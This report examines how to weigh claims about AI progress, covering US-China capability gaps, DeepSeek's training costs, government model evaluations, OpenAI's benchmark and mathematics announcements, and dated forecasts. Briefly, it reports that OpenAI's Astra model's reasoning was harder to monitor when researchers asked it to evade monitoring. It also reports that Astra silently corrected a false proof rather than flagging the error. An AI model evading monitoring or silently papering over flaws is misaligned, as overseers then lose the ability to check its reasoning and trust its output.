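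Narrower plans contain targets that are easier to test. The industry ministry's plan for 2018 to 2020, which DigiChina's *Translation* covers, included concrete measures such as 96 percent average accuracy in recognising spoken Chinese. An outsider could test that, given an agreed set of recordings. More recent targets are about how widely AI is used. The "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027. Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026) reported an industry ministry official's statement in July 2026 that AI had passed 30 percent penetration among large and medium-sized enterprises. The two percentages measure different things, and neither shows how capable the best Chinese model is.

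In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian argues that Americans who fear China is winning often mistake the ambitions in such documents for achievements. The equivalent mistake with weapons would be to count a planned missile as one already in use.

### How many months behind is China?

American officials have described the gap in very different ways, sometimes within the same week.

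| Date | Speaker | Claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 June 2025 | David Sacks, White House AI adviser | China is "maybe" three to six months behind |
| September 2025 | Michael Kratsios | The gap had begun to "close significantly" by 2024 |
| 13, 16 and 21 January 2026 | President Trump | The United States leads by "a tremendous amount", or "by a lot" |
| 21 January 2026 | Sacks | The United States is "in the lead", with better models and chips |
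| June 2026 | Scott Bessent, Treasury Secretary | America's "biggest risk" on AI is China getting ahead |
| July 2026 | Chinese industry ministry official | The world has downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times |

Only Sacks gave a number of months. He said China was three to six months behind the US in AI while warning against too much regulation, as Alper (2025) reported in *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*. Congress was then considering a ten-year freeze on state AI rules, according to CIO Dive. The White House later explained that Sacks had meant models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*. On another occasion he put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". He may have thought the lead had changed, but he used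 both figures to argue for moving faster.

Trump's claim that the U.S. leads China in AI "by a lot" is compatible with almost any gap. Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*, rated it half true because experts put the lead in models at a few months, while the lead in chips was large. A president who wants credit for the lead has reason to exaggerate it, while an adviser who wants fewer rules may understate it. Understating the lead can inflate the threat from China, just as claims about a rival's weapons can inflate the threat from that rival.

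Several organisations have measured the gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro model in April (CAISI, 2026), and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a model from another Chinese developer. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested both models on hacking tasks.

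| Date | Measured by | Comparison | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2026 | Epoch AI | Chinese models against American ones, average since 2023 | 7 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | About 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open models against the best models of any kind | 4 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, all subjects | About 6 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking only | About 4 |
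| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 |

CAISI did not state a lag for GLM-5.2. The lag figures come from comparing the model's June 2026 release with the releases of the American models it matched, which were GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and, on hacking, Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

These results don't contradict each other, because open models, which anyone can download, and models made by Chinese companies are different groups. The two overlap heavily, but an American company can release an open model and a Chinese company can keep its best one closed. The gap also depends on the subject. GLM-5.2 was closer to the American models on hacking than overall. Within hacking, UK AISI found that it was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven behind on a long simulated attack against a company network. UK AISI had fewer of these long exercises, so it treated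 that comparison as weaker evidence.

Some organisations measure the gap in test scores, which can make it look much smaller. In April 2026, a week before CAISI published its figure of eight months, Michigan Public (2026) cited a Stanford report's finding that the performance gap had "effectively closed". In October, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). They compared DeepSeek's score of 81.1 on one public test, LiveBench, with the best American score of 83.4.

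Small differences near the top of a test can hide large differences in ability. CAISI deals with this by giving each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assuming that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Under this formula, a given advantage in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same amount on every task, though its effect on the score can vary. On a science test in CAISI's study, GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 90 percent, a gap of six points. On a test of abstract puzzles, they scored 79 and 46 percent, a gap of 33 points. GPT-5.5's odds of success were 2.7 times DeepSeek's on the first test and 4.4 times on the second, so the two gaps are much closer in odds than in points. CAISI combines all the tests into one estimate of ability, then finds when American models reached the same level.

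Four days after the Bloomberg report, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) also reported the 3 percent figure. China Daily is a state newspaper, but its article probably repeated the existing claim rather than providing independent confirmation from China.

A lag in months shows how long ago American models were as good as today's Chinese ones, but Chinese developers may need more or less time than that to match today's American models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought unusually large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026. With a lag of four to eight months, Chinese models would match them between August and December. However, UK AISI warned that its result could not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

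By July, the next strong Chinese model, Kimi K3, had not matched the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. On a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so on about 20. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* later reported that the overall gap between Chinese and American models could widen to nine months, as the United States restricted access to chips and American companies made their models harder to copy.

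### DeepSeek's six-million-dollar model

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had cost $5.576 million, which it calculated by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated in the same report that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the price of buying the chips.

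Many people took the V3 figure as the cost of catching up with America. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that reasons step by step, and commentators attached the V3 figure to it. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* repeats this version. Nvidia, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, which, like the V3 figure, covered only chip time.

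Sacks called the $6 million figure "highly misleading" because it excluded equipment and research, and said that at best it described the final training run. He cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had spent more than $1 billion on its computers. Sacks was right about what the figure covered, but DeepSeek had said much the same in its report, so he was mainly correcting a popular misreading. Because his evidence came from a private firm, his statement adds little to that firm's estimate.

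Outsiders can roughly check the chip time DeepSeek reported for training its model. DeepSeek published the model, which uses about 37 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to process each fragment of text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per fragment, and DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion fragments, which makes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Dividing this by the 2.66 million chip-hours reported for the main training stage gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly a third of its rated speed at standard precision. That rate is ordinary, so the reported chip time is believable, although the check relies on DeepSeek's own figure for the number of fragments.

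American officials also objected that DeepSeek had relied on other companies' work. Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that it had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. In April 2026 Kratsios accused Chinese companies more generally of extracting capabilities from American systems, and the Chinese embassy replied that it opposed "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies". If Sacks was right, OpenAI had paid part of the cost of developing DeepSeek's model.

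The $5.6 million figure is relevant to forecasting how soon a laboratory that already has the recipe and the chips could train a similar model. The $1 billion figure is more relevant to a newcomer, which would also have to pay for the failed experiments. A forecaster who used the smaller figure for a newcomer would predict its arrival too early.

### Governments that publish their tests

CAISI and UK AISI also make official statements, but they support them with evidence that ministers' statements usually lack. CAISI chose its tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro before it saw the results, and published its scores and statistical method. Two of the nine tests used non-public problems, so DeepSeek had little chance to train on them. CAISI also reran a test that DeepSeek had reported and got the same result, which makes it less likely that a setup error by CAISI explains V4's poor results on other tests.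 The choice of tests made a big difference, because V4 looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek selected.

The evaluators are still part of governments that have their own interests. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and NIST describes the centre as a key element in its efforts to advance American leadership in AI. CAISI therefore has some reason to judge Chinese models inferior. Its July finding that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier than DeepSeek V4 Pro had been is slight evidence against such a bias. UK AISI, using its own short hacking tasks, also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6. This is useful corroboration, though the two institutes work together and are not fully independent.

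Governments depend on developers for access to some models. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and run it on its own servers without needing anyone's permission. It reached the American models through online services and tested versions that the public can't use, with some of the safeguards switched off. With those safeguards on, the American models would have refused some hacking tasks and scored lower, and GLM-5.2's lag behind them would have looked shorter. The measured lag therefore depends partly on the cooperation of American companies.

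The institutes tested Kimi K3 before its developer, Moonshot AI, had released it for download. Because of how it was hosted, they ran only some of their tests, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark. An evaluator can also underestimate the abilities of a model that it can run freely. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, and found that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. UK AISI acknowledged that it had not tuned its set-up to the open models and had probably underestimated them slightly.

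An official report can include numbers that the government didn't measure itself. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, but this estimate comes from outside data. The institute also told readers not to treat the report as a forecast. It keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't rerun those tests.

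### Claims about military AI

Defence ministries publish much less evidence than these institutes. Their promises are easiest to judge when they include a number and a date. In August 2023 the US Deputy Defense Secretary, Kathleen Hicks, promised to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, under a programme called Replicator. By the end of that period the Pentagon had delivered hundreds, according to press reports. The systems existed, so the promise was a fair guide to the technology, but it overstated how many could be produced in time.

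In April 2024 the US Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA announced that AI software had flown a modified F-16 in practice dogfights against a human pilot in September 2023. Safety pilots sat in the aircraft, and officials would not say who won. A forecaster can use the announcement to date the "shown once" stage, but not to judge whether the software fights well.

Autonomy is also harder to observe than a missile's range, because a drone that picks its own target can look just like one that a person is steering. In 2021 a UN panel on Libya reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones could attack without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer's chief executive said they could not attack unless an operator pressed a button, and film of an attack would not settle the disagreement.

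China's government wrote in a 2019 defence white paper that its armed forces still lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. That statement reassured neighbours and supported requests for money, so it was not clearly against the government's interest. The State Council's 2017 plan named national defence as a field for AI but did not specify what any weapon would do or when.

### What an institution is said to believe

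Forecasters also hear claims about what a government privately thinks, for example that a ministry expects human-level AI by 2030. Even if the person passing this on has good contacts, those contacts are probably not typical officials. Officials who talk to an AI researcher tend to share the researcher's interests, and they have reason to sound more sympathetic than they are. The researcher may also gain from the claim, since funders prefer to support researchers whose ideas a ministry likes. A researcher who reports that the ministry disagrees with them usually has less to gain, so that report deserves somewhat more trust.

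Even a direct quotation can rest on evidence that readers can't trace. In April 2026 Bessent said he had "seen studies" that the United States would have 70 or 80 percent of the world's computing power in a few years (Miami Herald, 2026). He didn't name the studies, so a reader can't tell whether they were independent of the companies building the data centres. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and had large numbers of restricted Nvidia chips. Nvidia disputed the chip claim. A forecaster can't judge the official's access or record, so the source gets an F for reliability under the Admiralty Code.

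Accounts based on published documents are easier to check, though they can still go beyond the evidence. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* concludes that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through industry and public services and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work). The national programmes it cites support this reading of their main purpose. But the programmes would look much the same if a few senior leaders also wanted general intelligence, and those leaders' views could affect when it is built more than the average opinion in the ministries.

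## How well do AI developers' announced milestones survive outside checks?

In the best-known cases of 2025 and 2026, outsiders who checked AI developers' announcements mostly confirmed the results, but the developers' descriptions often suggested a broader ability than those results supported.

### One model, two scores

When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, it wrote in the launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. People can solve all of the games. A model saturates a test when it scores so high that the test can no longer distinguish it from a better model.

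ARC Prize, which built the test, ran Astra itself and published two sets of scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, one for each harness it used. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model remembers and which tools it can use. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness used OpenAI's features, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long sessions. These are some of the scores, in percent.

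| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

OpenAI's figure was therefore correct, and an outsider had measured it. But the harness affected the score more than the reasoning effort did. With OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than at maximum effort in the standard harness.

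The 99.9 percent score is the relevant one for judging whether a business can now buy a system that masters such games, since any software developer can use the features, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Measuring how much Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, requires scores from the same harness, which were 62.7 percent for Astra and 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

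OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 beside Sol's 7.8 percent. A footnote mentioned that Astra's settings were different, but the comparison spread without it, and The Next Web admitted that its own launch coverage had left it out. OpenAI knew how much the settings mattered. Five weeks earlier, its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued that the standard harness understated Sol's performance. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it left out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. If OpenAI was right in July, Sol's 7.8 percent was too low a baseline for Astra in September.

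Some of the launch scores also changed after publication. Emily Forlini, a journalist, compared archived copies of the post and found five altered figures. One was the score of a rival model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which fell from 87.8 to 78 percent on a hard mathematics test and then settled at 83. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points with the model version and set-up. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, criticised the practice of rerunning tests until the number improves, which they called "benchmaxxing". Either way, a forecaster should ignore a lead of three or four points in a developer's own table, but a rise from 7.8 to 62.7 is far too large to explain in that way.

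Faulty tests can also distort announced scores. In February 2026 OpenAI audited part of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that developers had used for years to announce progress. It examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4 percent) had checks that rejected correct solutions. A flawless programmer could therefore fail up to 16 percent of the whole set. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. Because these errors push scores in both directions, the date on which a model first passed 90 percent is a poor guide to when it could program well. OpenAI later found flawed tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, as well.

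### From a test score to a broad ability

Even a sound test, fairly scored, measures only what it contains. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford guide for policymakers, suggests asking what exactly the developer claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. The guide separates things a test can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from abstract qualities that it can't, such as intelligence.

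Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, as their worked example. Experts with doctorates get only 65 percent right. The researchers conclude that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer such questions in those three sciences. It gives weaker support to a claim about specialised science in general, because the test omits fields such as medicine and has no open-ended questions, and hardly any to a claim that the model reasons like a graduate, because nobody has shown that the score predicts reasoning outside science.

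They also list five kinds of validity. The last column of this table applies them to the idea that Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score shows human-level intelligence.

| Validity | Question | Astra on ARC-AGI-3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | It covers only games with fixed rules and definite goals |
| Criterion | Does the result agree with an established measure? | Not on the Artificial Analysis index, where Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9 |
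| Construct | Does the test measure the ability it is meant to measure? | Partly, but the score depends heavily on how software handles memory |
| External | Does the result carry over to other settings? | ARC Prize warns that the games lack the complexity of the real world |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the score? | OpenAI used it to declare an AGI era, according to The Next Web |

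The disagreement under criterion validity is striking because the Artificial Analysis index combines many tests of knowledge, coding and reasoning. OpenAI introduced Astra as the world's most intelligent model in its launch post, but also printed both index scores there, along with 65.7 for Claude Fable 5.1. A huge gain on one test and almost none on another can both be real. Astra had become much better at exploring unfamiliar games, but that doesn't mean it had improved at everything else.

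ARC Prize was more careful. It compared Astra with the median number of moves that members of the public needed to finish each level, and found that Astra used fewer on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, described this as reaching human parity "on the benchmark". The organisation also said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

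### Claims about mathematics

Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it, so OpenAI's claims about mathematics have had unusually thorough checks. The table gives the status of those claims at the end of November 2026.

| Date of claim | OpenAI's claim | What outsiders found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | False, because the solutions were already in print |
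| February 2026 | Attempts at ten research problems set by others | At least five probably right, one confident answer wrong |
| May 2026 | A disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture | Confirmed |
| 8 September 2026 | A solution to the Navier-Stokes problem | Theorem probably proved, written proof still in doubt |
| 6 October 2026 | 722 manuscripts on hundreds of problems | Three withdrawn, others corrected, most not fully checked |
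| 26 October 2026 | A proof that Yang-Mills theory exists | Confirmed after reviewers set stricter tests |

The first claim failed an outside check within days. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them open for decades, Sherwood News reported. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that GPT-5 had only found existing papers, and called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Fortune (2025). Bloom marked a problem as open if he did not know of a solution. Other OpenAI researchers had echoed the claim before Weil deleted it, The Decoder reported, but repeating a colleague's claim does not corroborate it. The episode did show that GPT-5 could search mathematical literature well, which is useful but a much smaller achievement than solving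 open problems.

In February, OpenAI tried all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge set by outsiders, and published its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). After hearing from experts, the company thought at least five were probably correct, but another it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Because OpenAI did not choose the problems, readers could see its failures as well as its successes.

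The unit-distance result concerned how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) reported that this time the company published supporting remarks from mathematicians, including Bloom. His support was good evidence because he had publicly contradicted OpenAI seven months earlier. Others later translated the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Epoch AI notes that the written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version 1.2 million lines.

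Lean was also important in the Navier-Stokes case. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. Mathematicians told NPR that they believed the proof was technically correct but had learned little from its 166 dense pages (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) then showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean code did not match the written proof. One estimate in the written proof uses four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean version needs five, so the code supports a weaker estimate.

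A small example from the same study shows how a correct Lean proof can accompany a faulty paper. Take the polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

which is never negative when x is at least −1. Bastounis and colleagues gave Astra a false proof, which factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for that argument in Lean. The correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). Astra quietly fixed the mistake and returned a Lean proof that passed. The theorem was true and the Lean proof was valid, but the argument on paper was still wrong.

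Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes OpenAI's Navier-Stokes theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI said its models might have produced two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The Lean proof is enough for a capability timeline because it shows that an AI system could settle the problem, but a mathematician who wants to build on the written proof still has to check it.

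Someone also has to check that the theorem in the code matches the one announced. Yang-Mills theory underlies the standard account of three of the four fundamental forces, and mathematicians had wanted a proof that it exists as a consistent theory. OpenAI gave its proof to a committee of five physicists. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang-Mills. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed.

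The physicists focused on whether the definitions and the problem statement matched the standard ones, according to an earlier statement by Douglas and colleagues. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The result covers only half of the prize problem, because it leaves open whether the theory rules out massless particles. OpenAI had convened the committee, which might have biased it in the company's favour, but its members publicly criticised OpenAI for not properly crediting earlier work.

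On the same day as the Yang-Mills claim, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems. The scientists who proposed the hypothesis joined the group examining the disproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. They are well suited to check it because they have a reason to look for mistakes.

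The 722 manuscripts are the hardest to assess. OpenAI released them on 6 October and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reported that OpenAI revised 14 more. Those 17 are 2.4 percent of the total, but that is not the error rate, because few of the manuscripts had been read closely. If experts had closely read only 100 by then, for example, the error rate among those would be 17 percent.

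By late November about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable and some to contain serious errors.

Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. The company gave the model about 4,000 problems and released 372 groups of results, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. If each group answers one problem, the model produced something worth releasing for about one in eleven problems. Willison (2026) had noticed the same omission in August, when OpenAI announced ten results that had cost less than $2,000 each but did not say how many attempts at that price had failed.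 Without the failures, a list of successes can show that a model has done something once, but not that it does it reliably.

### How much of the work did the AI do?

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. But according to the New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts could be true, because "helped" can mean anything from supplying the main idea to finishing the last step. A laboratory could confirm that the enzymes work as described without learning how much Claude had contributed.

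Two mathematicians working on fluid equations, Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. Infobae reported that OpenAI denied this. OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof built on methods Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished the job by the 1990s. He guessed that the other half of the problem was far off because it offers no such starting point. On this view, the proof is strong evidence that AI can complete a huge and difficult research programme that people have laid out, but weaker evidence that it can invent one.

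Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. The company acknowledged that its own models produced the ratings behind these figures, so they are not an independent check.

If Claude led 10 percent of the work in August and the rater wrongly credited it with 18 percent of the rest, the index would read 26 percent. But a rater with the same error rate would have reported at least 18 percent in February, so a constant bias can't explain the rise, though a growing one could. If researchers now hand Claude more of the work but still choose its direction, the rater will face more borderline cases and may get more of them wrong. Outsiders could test this by rating a sample of the same records.

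In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published two case studies with more demanding judges. AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from AI researchers' unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same outcome.

Two cases are too few to refute Anthropic's index. Even if agents succeeded in 26 percent of such projects, there would be a 55 percent chance of both failing. Anthropic's figure also measures who leads the work, while the case studies examine whether experts accept the outcome, and an agent can lead a project that fails.

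### Do admissions deserve more trust?

OpenAI wrote in its launch post that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level for cybersecurity in the company's own safety rules. This was partly a statement against interest, because OpenAI accepted limits on its product. The public version of Astra refuses to write working exploits for software flaws, and its safety checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

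The admission, like OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2, may also have been an advertisement. Companies that defend networks want a model that finds flaws other models miss, and few descriptions attract them more than "too dangerous to release in full". OpenAI announced the Critical level in the same section as a perfect score on a hacking test. It also planned to loosen the restrictions for defensive work within weeks, so it was giving up little, and only briefly.

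The designation could still be correct, and OpenAI offered more specific support for it. On a test that OpenAI built itself, using flaws discovered in the previous three months, Astra scored 39.0 percent and Sol 5.5 percent. These flaws were unlikely to have appeared in Astra's training data. Sol's score was one of the figures that changed after the launch, rising for a time to 11.5 percent, but Astra's would still be more than three times as high.

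Less prominently in the post, OpenAI admits that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests where researchers asked the model to evade monitoring. This admission deserves more trust because it is unlikely to attract customers and gives critics and regulators a reason to object.

Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress. Investors would probably have preferred to hear that Claude had doubled the pace, but that would also have been a reason to demand stricter safeguards, so the company had incentives in both directions. The finding is compatible with the 26 percent index, because Claude can lead a quarter of the work without doubling the overall pace.

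Assurances that a model is not dangerous are even weaker evidence. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on biological weapons and hacking. He argued that the companies mostly did not explain why their results implied safety, or what result would have changed their minds. For example, OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, yet the company concluded that the model had not reached the dangerous level.

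Stein-Perlman also argued that companies underestimated their models by testing them badly. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with a better set-up, the score on one group of tasks rose from 5 to 100 percent. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on a test of AI research skill, and later about 0.72 after it allowed several attempts. Extra attempts help a lot because a model that solves a task one time in ten has a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. His examples concern models from 2025, and he chose them because the testing was bad, so they don't show how large the usual error is. They do suggest that developers' tests err towards underestimation, so a developer that reports "no dangerous capability found" may have a more capable model than its tests showed.

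### When did the capability exist?

A capability often exists before its developer announces it. According to OpenAI's statement, which the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* reproduces in part, the company's model produced its Yang-Mills proof on 9 September 2026 and the Lean version was complete on 16 October. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October, 47 days after the model produced the proof, and the physicists said on 10 November that they were satisfied. A forecaster who waited for outside confirmation would have dated the capability two months late.

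The delay between a result and its announcement varies too much for forecasters to subtract a standard number of days. OpenAI began its Navier-Stokes effort on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a related problem. It had a Lean proof by 6 September and announced it two days later, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. A company has a reason to publish at once if it fears a rival will publish first, but otherwise it can wait for the checks to finish.

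The stage a capability has reached also matters. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier-Stokes problem, reportedly at a cost of millions of dollars. That is a capability "shown once". The Indian Express reported that a single agent with a single prompt produced nearly all of the results released in October, at an average cost equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. That is closer to something OpenAI could sell, but the company had not released the model by late November.

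Outsiders can't rerun an unreleased model, so they can check its results but not how it got them. In July 2025 OpenAI reported that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. Three former medallists graded the proofs, according to The Decoder, but nobody outside OpenAI could confirm the conditions the model worked under or count the failed attempts.

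Public releases trail capabilities by even longer than announcements do. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an OpenAI paper that appeared by 1 August 2026, credited its results to an internal version of Astra more than a month before customers could use the model. On 29 July, OpenAI was still defending Sol's low score of 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Anyone who took that score as the limit of what OpenAI could do that week would have been wrong if the internal Astra was already close to the version that scored 62.7 percent in September.

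## How have AI leaders' dated forecasts and targets turned out?

AI leaders also announce capabilities that do not exist yet and give dates for them. Most of the best-known dates have proved too early, by months for AI-written code and by years for self-driving cars. But OpenAI's official forecast of scientific discoveries was much too cautious.

The table scores nine statements. Taylor judged three of them in *2025 in AI predictions*, as part of a yearly exercise. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also judged one of those three in detail in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Elon Musk runs Tesla and the AI developer xAI, Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, and Sam Altman runs OpenAI. Julian Schrittwieser is a researcher at Anthropic, and Gary Marcus is a prominent critic of the AI industry. METR is a research group that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, based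 on how long a skilled person would need to do them.

| Speaker and date | Words | Deadline | Outcome | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musk, April 2019 | "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | Missed, with 811 authorised in Texas by October 2026 | State vehicle records |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | Mostly false | Taylor |
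| Musk, January 2025 | "launching unsupervised Full Self-Driving as a paid service in Austin in June" | June 2025 | Launched on 22 June, but with safety monitors in the cars | Press and passengers |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "three to six months" until AI is "writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Probably false | Redwood Research, Taylor |
| Amodei, March 2025 | In twelve months AI "may be" writing essentially all of it | March 2026 | Not reached, but "may" makes it hard to score | The company's own count |
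| Marcus, 2025 | "No single system will solve more than 4" of ten hard tasks | End of 2025 | Correct | Taylor |
| Schrittwieser, 2025 | Models will "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours)" | Mid-2026 | Correct, if succeeding half the time is enough | METR's measurements |
| OpenAI, 2025 | "In 2026, we expect AI to be capable of making very small discoveries" | 2026 | Far too cautious | Mathematicians and physicists who checked its proofs |
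| Altman, October 2025 | A goal of an "automated AI research intern by September of 2026" | September 2026 | Declared met | The company itself |

We can't estimate a success rate from nine famous statements. Taylor found that most of the predictions about 2025 in her collection overestimated AI, but she points out that people who make striking near-term predictions about AI tend to expect the most from it.

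Scoring forecasts only as true or false also leaves out how far off they were. Taylor's collection includes a prediction by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025. None did, but a later OpenAI model probably settled one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026, about eight months after the deadline. OpenAI officially forecast that AI would make only "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in "2028 and beyond". McLau's failed forecast was therefore probably closer to the truth than the company's more careful one.

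### Musk's moving dates

Musk has been giving dates for self-driving cars since 2013. Of 24 dated predictions he made between then and July 2023, 22 failed outright and two partly came true. In September 2024, a judge dismissed a lawsuit by Tesla investors over such statements, treating the statements as puffery.

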